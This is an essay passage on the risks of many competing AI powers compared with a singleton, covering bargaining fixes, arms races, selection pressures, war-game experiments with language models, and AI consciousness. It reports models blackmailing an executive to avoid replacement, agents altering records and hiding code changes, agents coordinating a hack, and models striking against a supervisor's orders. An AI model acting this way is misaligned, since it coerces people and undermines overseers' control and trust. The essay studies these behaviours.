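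An agent can therefore insist that its opponent's demands stay the same whether or not the agent accepts the fallback, a condition DiGiovanni calls *participation independence*. This condition may not be enough, because Alice might demand 7 units from everyone if she expects most opponents to accept a fallback. A stricter condition, *foreknowledge independence*, requires her to demand what she would have demanded if she had known in advance that Bob would refuse the fallback. DiGiovanni reports that some researchers consider this condition important, but that the argument for it is less clear.

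Surrogate goals may avoid the problem if agents adopt them early. An AI that already dreads the platinum sphere still loses something it cares about when bargaining fails, so it has no new reason to take risks. But an owner who chooses the AI's demands first and adds the surrogate goal later can be reckless, knowing that the sphere is harmless. DiGiovanni's *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans* (2026) describes a possible risk that surrogate goals will work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

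Bob might also refuse any fallback that would replace war in order to look dangerous, since Alice may then think him more committed and give way. Alice may also fear that offering a fallback makes her look weak and encourages Bob to demand more. DiGiovanni replies that she can limit the offer to opponents who don't bargain harder against agents that make one. Bob would then lose the fallback by bargaining harder, so he couldn't count on it to make a higher demand safe. But this won't deter Bob if he never wanted the fallback. He might also judge opponents only by whether they offer fallbacks at all, because looking more closely could leave him open to exploitation.

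Finally, Alice and Bob may prefer different improvements. A simulated war might favour the side with better weapons, while a lottery with equal chances would favour the weaker side. The lists of acceptable outcomes partly solve this by securing a minimum for each side. Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied the problem in randomly generated two-player games. Allowing payments made safe Pareto improvements available more often but tended to make it harder to agree on one, because the players could then argue over how to divide the gains.

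### Keeping the option open

DiGiovanni expects AI systems to adopt safe Pareto improvements by default, but not with overwhelming probability. A hasty commitment could rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed every human, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, because nobody would be left to approve it. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans.

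In its April 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk aims to prevent such mistakes. Its researchers plan to test AI models, study when agents would agree to safe Pareto improvements, and prepare AI systems to take over some of this research. They also want to persuade AI companies to preserve the option of using safe Pareto improvements where this takes little effort. The Center announced a training course for August 2026, partly because it estimated that only the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff worked on the subject.

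The tests look for clear mistakes, such as recommending an irreversible commitment without considering alternatives, or misunderstanding what a safe Pareto improvement is even after reading a definition. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) announced a brief report on the first tests, which examined whether models were willing to make commitments that unwisely ruled out safe Pareto improvements. The update gave no failure rates. In the agenda, DiGiovanni thinks it plausible that clear failures will appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and says it is unclear how much we can learn about later models from today's. The agenda also reports, from informal experience, that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

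### How much of the case against many powers would remain

If every power adopted these methods and everyone trusted them, executed threats and failed bargains would cause little suffering. A divided civilization would then lose one of its main disadvantages compared with a singleton.

Partial adoption would help less. Renegotiation requires both sides to take part, so if nine in ten powers adopted it independently, it would cover 81 per cent of pairs (0.9 × 0.9). In the earlier example of a thousand powers playing the ten-unit game, this would reduce the expected number of wars from about 3,200 to about 600, provided demands didn't rise. Surrogate goals might spread more easily, because a target can adopt one alone, but it still has to convince potential threateners that it has done so.

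The remaining threats could also be the worst. A sadist gains nothing from burning money instead of making minds suffer. A threatener who wants to frighten other powers may prefer an act those powers also dread. If such agents make the most severe threats, deflecting 90 per cent of all threats could remove much less than 90 per cent of the suffering.

Surrogate goals would also not protect minds that suffer as a by-product of ordinary production, and an extortionist could use the resources it gained to run more such minds. Under simulated wars and fair lotteries, each side's share would still depend on how well it could have fought, so the powers would have good reason to build weapons even if they stopped fighting real wars.

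## Arms races and selection among competing agents

Rival powers can cause suffering without fighting a war or carrying out a threat. In an arms race, anything a power spends on its workers' welfare leaves it less to spend on competing. Over a long period, the powers that spend the most on growth may also end up with most of the resources, even if most powers began with kinder values.

### Why both sides arm

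Suppose two powers, A and B, each produce 10 units a year. Arming uses 3 units. If only one arms, it can take 5 units from the other without a fight. The table gives A's yearly income, then B's.

| | B arms | B doesn't arm |
|---|---|---|
| **A arms** | 7, 7 | 12, 5 |
| **A doesn't arm** | 5, 12 | 10, 10 |

A does better by arming no matter what B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore arm and get 7 each, although each would have got 10 if neither had armed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

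How much suffering results from spending 6 units a year on weapons depends on who makes and operates the weapons, and on what the powers give up to pay for them. Suppose A's weapons factories use digital workers that can feel, and treating them decently would cost 1 more unit a year. A might care about them and still refuse, because B could then outspend it on weapons. If fear makes a military mind react faster, A might also build one that is constantly afraid, without having time to find out whether the fear is felt.

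If the same choice comes up every year, A and B can each agree to stay unarmed as long as the other does. Breaking the agreement brings 12 units once and 7 a year afterwards, while keeping it brings 10 every year. If each values next year's income at δ times this year's, keeping the agreement pays when

10 ≥ 12(1 − δ) + 7δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.4.

Patient AI systems would easily meet this condition. But each must also be able to see whether the other has armed, and a year of secret arming must not be enough to win outright. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes a programming contest about cheating on a nuclear arms treaty. The winner wrote inspection software that could give a false positive for an object containing very little nuclear material.

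A singleton has no rival to arm against. It would still need a way to prevent rebellion, but it could use the extra resources needed to treat its workers decently without falling behind a competitor.

### Cutting safety to finish first

Competitors racing for a decisive technology have a reason to take risks as well as to spend resources. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models human teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The same model could describe AI systems racing to build more powerful successors.

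Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When µ is high, capability matters more for finishing first than reducing safety does.

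Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all of them choose the same s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But if it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n on average. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

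se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

With n teams and enmity e, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. If µ = 2 and enmity is at its maximum (e = 1), two teams take no risks, while five teams have a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity among the five lowers that chance to 20 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. These are the model's probabilities of disaster for µ = 2 and e = 1:

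| What teams know about capabilities | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Inspections that help AI systems avoid war could therefore make a race between them riskier by revealing their relative strength. But secrecy makes it harder to agree to stop racing.

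Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The model treats every disaster as equally bad, so it doesn't measure suffering. An accident that destroyed all sentient life would end suffering wherever it struck, while an AI that escaped control and ran billions of miserable workers would create a great deal. An established singleton would have no reason to cut safety precautions to beat a rival. But if it came to power by winning such a race, it may have flaws caused by rushed development.

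### How growth crowds out everything else

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asks what colonists would be like after a very long competition for unclaimed stars. In the model, small ships called seeds land at a star, grow into a colony, and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights over empty stars, so whoever reaches a star first keeps it. Colonies have different values, or values that can change, and each decides when to launch its seeds and how fast they travel.

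Suppose each colony at the frontier launches 1,000 seeds, and on average two survive to found new colonies. A colony could launch earlier, when it has the resources for only 500 seeds. On average one would survive, which is enough to continue the line, and its descendants would gradually pull ahead of everyone else's and become the new frontier. This continues until no line can go faster without dying out. At that point each frontier colony has on average one surviving successor, and colonies that keep resources back for their inhabitants' comfort have fallen behind.

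Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. If colonists left behind kept their ancestors' preferences, they would try to catch up with the frontier instead of building lasting civilizations, so few would remain in the regions already crossed. This would limit how many minds could suffer there, although slower waves of colonists with other values might follow.

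The argument depends on selection over many generations. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops between stars with long-range settlement, which takes only a few generations and so leaves less time for selection. In a later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says the colonists' character depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

Even a short race might favour some values over others. According to *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, we should expect values that encourage expansion to be more common among the civilizations that expand most, all else being equal. Compassion could be a handicap because an agent that fears spreading suffering may delay its expansion to work out how to avoid it, while indifferent agents expand first.

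In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) applies similar reasoning to an economy of uploads and AI systems, which could copy themselves almost instantly. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows by 5 per cent a year. The other spends some of its income on its members' welfare and grows by 4 per cent. After 100 years the second group owns about 28 per cent of the total, and after 500 years less than 1 per cent.

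Bostrom distinguishes two ways of losing such a competition. The second group might keep getting richer while its share shrinks, so its members still live well but almost everyone else lives under the first group's rules. Or the first group might eventually take the second group's property and drive it to extinction. If the second group expects this, it may cut welfare spending long before it is in danger.

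Assadi offers the spread of farming as a precedent. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so there were more of them and they tended to win fights over territory. Most people would probably not have chosen the change, but nobody could decide for humanity as a whole.

### Rewards for beating others

A competitor can also improve its relative position by harming its rivals. Training that rewards agents for outperforming rivals could therefore make them spiteful, as Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton warn in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*.

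Suppose two agents, A and B, have 10 points each, and A can give up 1 point to destroy 3 of B's, leaving A with 9 and B with 7. This lowers A's reward if developers reward agents for their own scores, but turns a tie into a win if they keep only the agent with the higher score. An agent could learn to do this as a calculated move, but one that liked harming its opponents would score just as well, and would go on harming them when there was nothing to win.

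This kind of harm is most advantageous when there are few competitors. With n agents, destroying 3 points of one rival's score lowers the average score of A's rivals by 3/(n − 1). A loses 1 point, so it gains relative to that average only if n is less than 4. In a larger group, most of the benefit goes to rivals that gave up no points. Selection for spite may therefore be a greater danger in a world of two or three great powers than in a world of thousands, unless two leaders are so far ahead that only the gap between them matters.

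Developers can remove some of this pressure. Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents on absolute performance. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* proposes splitting contestants into two groups. Contestants play only against the other group, but the organizers rank them only against their own, so nobody gains by hurting an opponent.

Independent powers have no organizer to arrange their rivalry like this, but a singleton could arrange it for the agents under its rule. The singleton could still be spiteful itself, because an AI might also pick up spite by imitating vengeful humans, or because a reputation for vengeance had once helped it get its way.

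### Would the most productive minds suffer?

If competition eliminates concern for workers' welfare, what workers' lives are like will depend on which kind of mind does the work most cheaply. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2017) considers an economy of uploads whose owners want only profit. The owners would give workers whatever mood made them most productive, and could do so directly with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery. We could therefore infer little about how the workers felt from their long hours.

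The most productive mood for a digital worker might be joyful eagerness or an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. Most people today say they are fairly happy, averaging 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4 in worldwide surveys, but a mood that helped hunter-gatherers may not help software. Bostrom suggests that humans may be cheerful partly because cheerfulness made their ancestors popular. If so, a profit-seeking owner of digital workers might have no use for it. He finds no compelling reason to expect these workers to be happy, but he doesn't claim that they would be miserable.

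Hanson was more optimistic in the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group post on the same book. He argued that poor digital workers would have no pain, hunger, cold or sickness unless they wanted them, and that their surroundings would look luxurious, since virtual luxury costs little. Another participant replied that more single-minded competitors would replace any workers whom such luxuries distracted from work.

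There is also some reason to think efficient minds would suffer. Tomasik (2013) notes in *The Future of Darwinism* that suffering seems to be an important part of rapid learning, so competitive pressure to learn quickly might preserve it. But Bostrom thinks advanced artificial minds might eventually work without pleasure or pain, or without consciousness at all. He regards a rich civilization without conscious beings as a catastrophe, although it would contain no suffering.

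Selection for efficiency could therefore make misery pervasive in a divided civilization or eliminate it. Indifferent owners would use suffering workers if these were even slightly more productive. Compassionate owners would choose contented workers even if they were less productive, but competition would tend to drive these owners out.

### How compassion might survive

Cruelty uses resources too. A sadistic power that diverted enough resources to torture to slow its growth from 5 to 4 per cent would fall behind as fast as the compassionate group in the earlier example. Competition may therefore reduce cruelty that serves no other purpose, though not cruelty that frightens rivals or makes workers more productive.

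Trade also rewards agents that treat each other well. Tomasik expects cooperation among powerful agents to persist and even increase, because it helps them succeed, but is unsure whether compassion for the powerless will last. However, Heydon's *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* (2023) discusses a result by Forber and Smead in which greater benefits from prosocial behaviour make spite more likely to evolve.

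Tomasik also quotes an argument by Paul Christiano that natural selection favours patience, not selfishness. A compassionate group that cares about the distant future could reinvest everything now, grow at 5 per cent like its rivals, and spend its wealth on welfare later. In the example, it would keep half of all resources. But until the competition ends, the group may have to run its workers as cheaply as its rivals do, which could mean thousands or millions of years of the suffering it wants to prevent. Tomasik adds that selfish agents who expect to live for billions of years would be just as patient, and he expects altruism to survive only as a minority value.

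The competition might end if defence became much easier than attack, since a power could then spend on welfare without fear of conquest. Assadi notes that hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans were safe from farming societies before ships could reach them. The expansion of the universe will eventually separate groups of galaxies in the same way, but only after tens of billions of years. Nobody knows whether advanced weapons will favour the defender before then.

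AI systems may also be better than humans at keeping their values. They need not die of old age, and they could correct copying errors and restore an earlier version of themselves if their goals drifted. Bostrom agrees that preventing random errors should be feasible, but thinks that learning, enhancement and new combinations of mental modules could still change an agent's character unpredictably. Stable goals would also not stop rivals that had never cared about welfare.

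Assadi argues that only a world government, strong coordination between powers or a strong advantage for defence could prevent competition from determining the future. The probability that competition determines the future is therefore at least the probability that all three are missing. A divided civilization has no world government by definition. As an illustration, if coordination had a 60 per cent chance of failing and, given that failure, there were a 70 per cent chance that defence had no strong advantage, the probability would be at least 42 per cent. Assadi leaves open how good or bad such a future would be.

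### What a singleton could change

A power that protects welfare only within its own borders grows more slowly than its rivals, so selection continues between powers even if it stops inside one of them. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. A singleton could tax efficient ways of working that do nothing for welfare, subsidize better ones, or ban the most dangerous kinds of agent. A permanent alliance that no member could leave or overthrow could do the same, but it would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

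All this assumes that the singleton wants to protect the minds it rules. Tomasik is more hopeful about a future without Darwinian competition, but doesn't expect it to be free of suffering. Its rulers might still simulate nature or run learning programs that feel pain.

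## What experiments with current AI models show about threats and escalation

The case that a divided civilization would fight rests mostly on theoretical models of idealized agents. Researchers can test some of its premises on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which learn from human writing. They have put these systems in charge of imaginary states in a crisis and given them secrets they could use for blackmail. Many threatened and escalated, but how often they did so depended heavily on the scenario and on their training.

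### Eight countries run by one model

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight AI agents, all using the same model, run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day an agent could send messages and take up to three other actions, from trade talks to nuclear strikes. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no incident. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times from each starting point.

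Each action had a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack. All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the simulation's two weeks. The models also kept building up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed and gained benefits such as political stability.

In simulations that began without an incident, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them in 0.21 per cent of its actions. This came to an average of 1.2 nuclear strikes per simulation, because the eight countries took hundreds of actions in two weeks. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm chose nuclear strikes in about 7 per cent of its actions. It once explained, "We have it! Let's use it." The difference between the two versions of GPT-4 suggests that restraint came from this training and not from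 general ability.

Rivera and colleagues present their results as illustrating the risks. They gave the countries aims that sometimes conflicted, and some countries wanted to change the world order. The researchers note that humans tend to be more cautious in similar games.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games in total. Every turn, each side predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Nuclear actions sometimes escalated further by accident, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

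At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of games. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, only through accidents |

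Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks. In the earlier model of extortion, a threatener facing a 75 per cent chance of refusal would expect to gain only if the demand was worth more than three times what the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat. Even when de-escalating, the AI models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a token one to complete surrender.

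A calculating extortionist would give up against such opponents, but Payne's rules rewarded escalation directly. Whichever side escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. One side's gain was the other's loss, so the game had almost no equivalent of Fearon's bargaining range. The high rate of nuclear use is therefore better evidence of how models behave in a contest that rewards escalation than of how often they would start one.

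GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. In games without one, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its matches against other models. When it knew that the game would end on a certain turn, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six of its eight matches. Payne suspects that training had taught the model restraint, which it abandoned when it was otherwise certain to lose, but cannot prove this from outside OpenAI. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

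AI successors that expected to last for millions of years might face few fixed deadlines, but a rival's growing strength can create one, as in Fearon's model of shifting power. In games about rising and declining powers, the models Payne tested regularly argued for acting before the balance shifted. But the scenario encouraged this by including a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not return.

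The games also show why a good reputation may be poor evidence of peaceful intentions. Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. Its opponents had records of this but did not adapt.

### Without a menu or an opponent

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game between two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. The AI players set their own aims and could describe any move they liked. They avoided war, and did so again when the researchers gave one side more tactical nuclear weapons. The researchers then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear war followed.

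League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Unlike Payne's game, theirs let players choose their moves freely and assigned them no goals, so they can't say which difference made the players more peaceful. They propose running a few hundred games with one model, varying each feature separately. If the lack of assigned goals explains the result, that would be only partly reassuring, since an AI successor might well want to settle every dispute on its own terms.

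Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested models without an opponent. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to advise states in 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the state and the wording to produce 9,514 questions, and asked each model every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

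The models often contradicted themselves. A model's five answers to an escalation question all agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and something milder in others. A rival that simulated such a model only once to find out whether it would fight could easily get the wrong answer.

Jensen and colleagues also asked whether states should join agreements to limit nuclear weapons. Gemini refused about 70 per cent of the time. But when the researchers repeated a few of these questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A forced choice between cooperating and refusing would have hidden these proposals. Conditional cooperation also kept both sides unarmed in the repeated arms-race game.

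### Repeated games and copies of one model

Payne also summarizes an earlier study (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that betrayed it. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative, which was catastrophic against hostile opponents. Anthropic's Claude was more flexible. The tournaments were evolutionary, so they are relevant to the worry that competition would eliminate the kindest agents. The agents most at risk seem to be those that keep cooperating after a betrayal, since conditional cooperators can defend themselves.

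A civilization of copies of one model might be peaceful, however many powers it had, if the copies recognized their common interest. In Rivera and colleagues' study, copies of one model ran all the countries and still built up their armies. In Payne's study, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached nuclear use on the fourth turn, and one had won by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. Yet nominally separate agents can also act as one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, counted about 700 agents that joined the attack.

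Whether copies fight may therefore depend on their roles and goals. Payne and Rivera assigned their copies to rival states, and an AI power could put its own copies in similar roles by giving each a territory to defend.

### Blackmail to avoid replacement

In the surrogate-goal experiment, models only had to respond to threats. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reports tests of whether models would make threats. Sixteen models played "Alex", an AI that managed a fictional company's email and had instructions to serve American interests. Alex learned from the emails that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that an executive called Kyle was about to replace Alex with an AI that shared this outlook, and that Kyle was having an affair.

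Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96 per cent of trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. GPT-4o blackmailed him in 15 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick in almost none, though a small change to the prompt raised Llama's rate to 12 per cent. The blackmail counts as extortion by Elhauge's test, since Alex had no reason to expose the affair except to pressure Kyle. The rates count only threats, so they don't measure how often a model would have exposed Kyle if he had refused.

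Anthropic deliberately left Alex few alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to persuade Kyle, that the rest of the board was out of reach, and that anyone who replaced Kyle would agree with him. When models had an ethical way to achieve their goals, they generally chose it. No model misbehaved without a threat of replacement or a conflict with the company's aims, but either one alone could lead some models to misbehave.

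Some models resorted to blackmail even when Alex had no assigned goal and the replacement was a better model with the same priorities. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) argues that an agent concerned only with its goals should not mind such a replacement, so these models must have been responding to a threat to themselves. If advanced AI systems behaved this way, Clifton's "value handshake" would be harder to arrange, because two powers might agree on the goals of a joint successor and still refuse to be replaced by it. The paper also cites Gomez (2025), in which two models became coercive without a goal conflict or an imminent threat to their autonomy.

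Later Claude models did much better. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on Anthropic's test. Anthropic had trained them on stories in which AI characters in similar situations refuse to do harm and explain why. The company says that examples of good behaviour were not enough, and that teaching the model why bad behaviour is wrong worked best (quoted in Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*).

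A model that never blackmails anyone in 100 trials could still have a true blackmail rate of about 3 per cent in that scenario. Other situations may produce other kinds of misconduct. In a follow-up on simulated workplaces, Anthropic describes AI agents that altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.

### Dispositions, imitation or artefacts

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, argue that such threats are patterns of interaction learned from humans. They see blackmail as an extreme form of ordinary exchange, on the same scale as unequal treaties and take-it-or-leave-it offers. It combines the coercion found in relations of authority with the price found in a market. In their account, a language model learns this whole range from human texts. Safety training makes the cooperative patterns more likely but doesn't remove the others,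 which may return when a model has leverage, few alternatives and much to lose.

Others blame narrower kinds of text. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with little on how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and their private doubts seldom reach the training data. Anthropic believes that Claude's blackmail originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and eager to preserve itself.

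There is clear evidence of imitation. In Jensen and colleagues' study, models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, but in only about 10 per cent when advising the United States in the same situations. When China was the acting state, a quarter of the answers they reviewed mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. They also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommended nuclear strikes much less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. In League and Dawson's games set in the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened.

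But one model blackmailed Kyle in 96 per cent of trials and another in 9 per cent, and imitation alone doesn't explain the difference, since both presumably learned from much the same human writing. Differences in later training are a likelier cause. When Anthropic asked Claude to judge whether it was in a test, it misbehaved more after stating that the situation was real, so the models weren't simply playing along with a story they knew to be fictional.

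If stories about evil AI caused the blackmail, training on better stories should stop it, and Anthropic's later results fit this. If the cause is human bargaining in general, that training should fail in situations unlike those in the new stories. The altering of records in Anthropic's follow-up might be such a failure, but it isn't extortion, so it doesn't settle which explanation is right. The cause makes little difference to the victim, who gets the same email whether the model is copying a blackmailer or has blackmail as a goal.

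### What this says about successors

These experiments show that an ordinary goal and an obstacle can be enough to lead an AI to make threats, even if it isn't cruel. They also show that models differ widely in how readily they threaten and that training can change this quickly, so making threats isn't an unavoidable result of intelligence.

We can't use these percentages to estimate how often AI powers would fight. Developers have since replaced the models in these studies with more capable ones, and further progress could change the results in either direction. Better reasoning might help an AI find settlements that both sides prefer. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which better reasoning did not reduce the danger, and models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

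The war games also left out much of what might make AI powers different from states. Players could not inspect an opponent's code, bind themselves irrevocably, build a joint successor, or threaten to torture simulated minds that an opponent cared about. The closest any model came to such a threat was in one game where Gemini threatened to destroy an enemy's cities. GPT-5.2 never threatened civilians, even in its most extreme attacks, so models may differ in how readily they threaten bystanders.

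None of the experiments compared several powers with a single ruler. Alex was a subordinate, and a singleton might face similar blackmail from the agents that work for it. But the singleton could test its agents, find the behaviour and retrain them, as Anthropic did. Independent powers would have nobody above them to test and retrain them, and a power that gained from making threats would have little reason to train itself to stop.

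## Whether war between AI agents would harm anyone who can feel

A war between AI systems could destroy the industry of a whole solar system and waste a great deal of matter and energy without causing any suffering, if nothing in that system could feel. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares a rich civilization without conscious beings to "a Disneyland with no children". In a comparison of expected suffering, wars and threats therefore count against a divided civilization only if they affect beings that can feel.

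### Destruction without suffering

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) defines sentience as the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad. Suffering may require more than consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) summarizes four necessary conditions for suffering proposed by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. A system must be conscious, be able to have negative states, and have a sense of self, so that it experiences those states as its own. It must also be unable to recognize them as mere representations, because otherwise it could distance itself from them.

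An AI that controls a warship might detect damage to the hull and steer away from further damage without experiencing anything. Or it could be conscious but have no experiences that feel good or bad, like the hypothetical beings that the philosopher David Chalmers calls "Vulcans".

McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, argues that we can check whether a machine has negative states, meaning states that would feel bad if it were conscious, without first settling whether it is conscious. Sharks, for example, lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so we know they don't experience colour, whether or not they are conscious. Similarly, if the AI on the warship has no negative states, it cannot suffer. If it does have them, we know only that it would suffer if it were conscious. McClelland expects research to make steady progress on whether machines have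 negative states, but not on whether they are conscious.

Deleting an agent need not hurt it, because if its processor simply stops, there is no later moment at which it could feel anything. Frustrated goals don't have to feel bad either. Few people think a chess program is upset when it loses its queen, even though the loss makes it less likely to win. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might likewise feel nothing when an enemy burns down its factories.

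Some philosophers believe that an agent can matter morally just because it sets and pursues its own goals. Long and colleagues take this possibility seriously. If it is correct, destroying the paperclip AI could wrong it, though that harm would be different from suffering. If we count only suffering, a war that destroyed the computers running a million miserable workers could even be an improvement.

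### Five kinds of possible victim

The agents doing the fighting would suffer only if they were conscious and their losses felt bad to them. An arms race might favour soldiers that feel fear, but a power that could get the same performance from an unfeeling program would have no military reason to choose them. A soldier that expects to be restored from a backup may also have little reason to fear destruction.

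Digital workers and bystanders might escape much of what makes war terrible for human civilians. People freeze when a city loses power in winter, but digital minds would stop running, and if the power returned they might carry on without noticing the gap. Capture could be much worse, because an enemy that seized their hardware could copy them and run them however it liked. They would suffer if they were sentient and the treatment felt bad to them, but they might never say so, since Forethought points out that designers could create digital minds that never complain.

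Humans and many animals can certainly suffer, so a war between AI agents could harm any who lived within reach of the fighting. A successor civilization might keep a few humans or none, and it might contain far more animals than Earth does now. DiGiovanni describes how agents that value untouched nature could spread wildlife to other planets, where the animals would face predators and disease even in peacetime.

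Simulated people would suffer if the simulation were detailed enough to reproduce whatever gives rise to feeling. A rough statistical model of an opponent's army would not be that detailed. But DiGiovanni suggests that a civilization might simulate the evolution of other civilizations in detail to avoid harmful encounters with them, and might leave the suffering in because removing it would make the predictions less accurate. Rival powers have more reason than a singleton to run such simulations, since they have each other to predict.

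Finally, an agent might create beings in order to harm them, to carry out a threat. Other victims can suffer only if evolution or their makers happened to give them the capacity, but the agent would choose these beings because they could suffer, probably a great deal. They could therefore exist even if every soldier and worker in the civilization were a machine incapable of feeling.

### What theories of consciousness imply

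*What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (Klatzmann and Doerig, 2026) reports that scientists broadly agree that current AI systems are not conscious, but agree much less on why. The reason determines which kinds of machine could feel, and so whether future wars between AI agents could make them suffer.

*Computational functionalism* is the view that running the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware. The right computations might be those of a global workspace, in which many specialized systems share a limited-capacity channel that broadcasts information to all of them. If functionalism is right, all five kinds of victim could suffer, and a sufficiently accurate simulation of a prisoner in pain would be in pain. Long and colleagues consider the view neither clearly correct nor clearly incorrect.

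Chandaria and colleagues also observe that many features theorists associate with consciousness overlap with those general intelligence requires. AI systems capable of fighting over a galaxy might therefore be more likely to feel than today's chatbots. The researchers call this the most speculative part of their report and allow that intelligence and consciousness may go together only in living things.

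According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, not on what the system computes. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that an ordinary computer would probably divide into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran. Under the theory, an artificial brain made of silicon would be conscious if its causal structure closely resembled that of a human brain. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) reports that a computer simulating a simple integrated system has a fundamentally different causal structure from the system it simulates.

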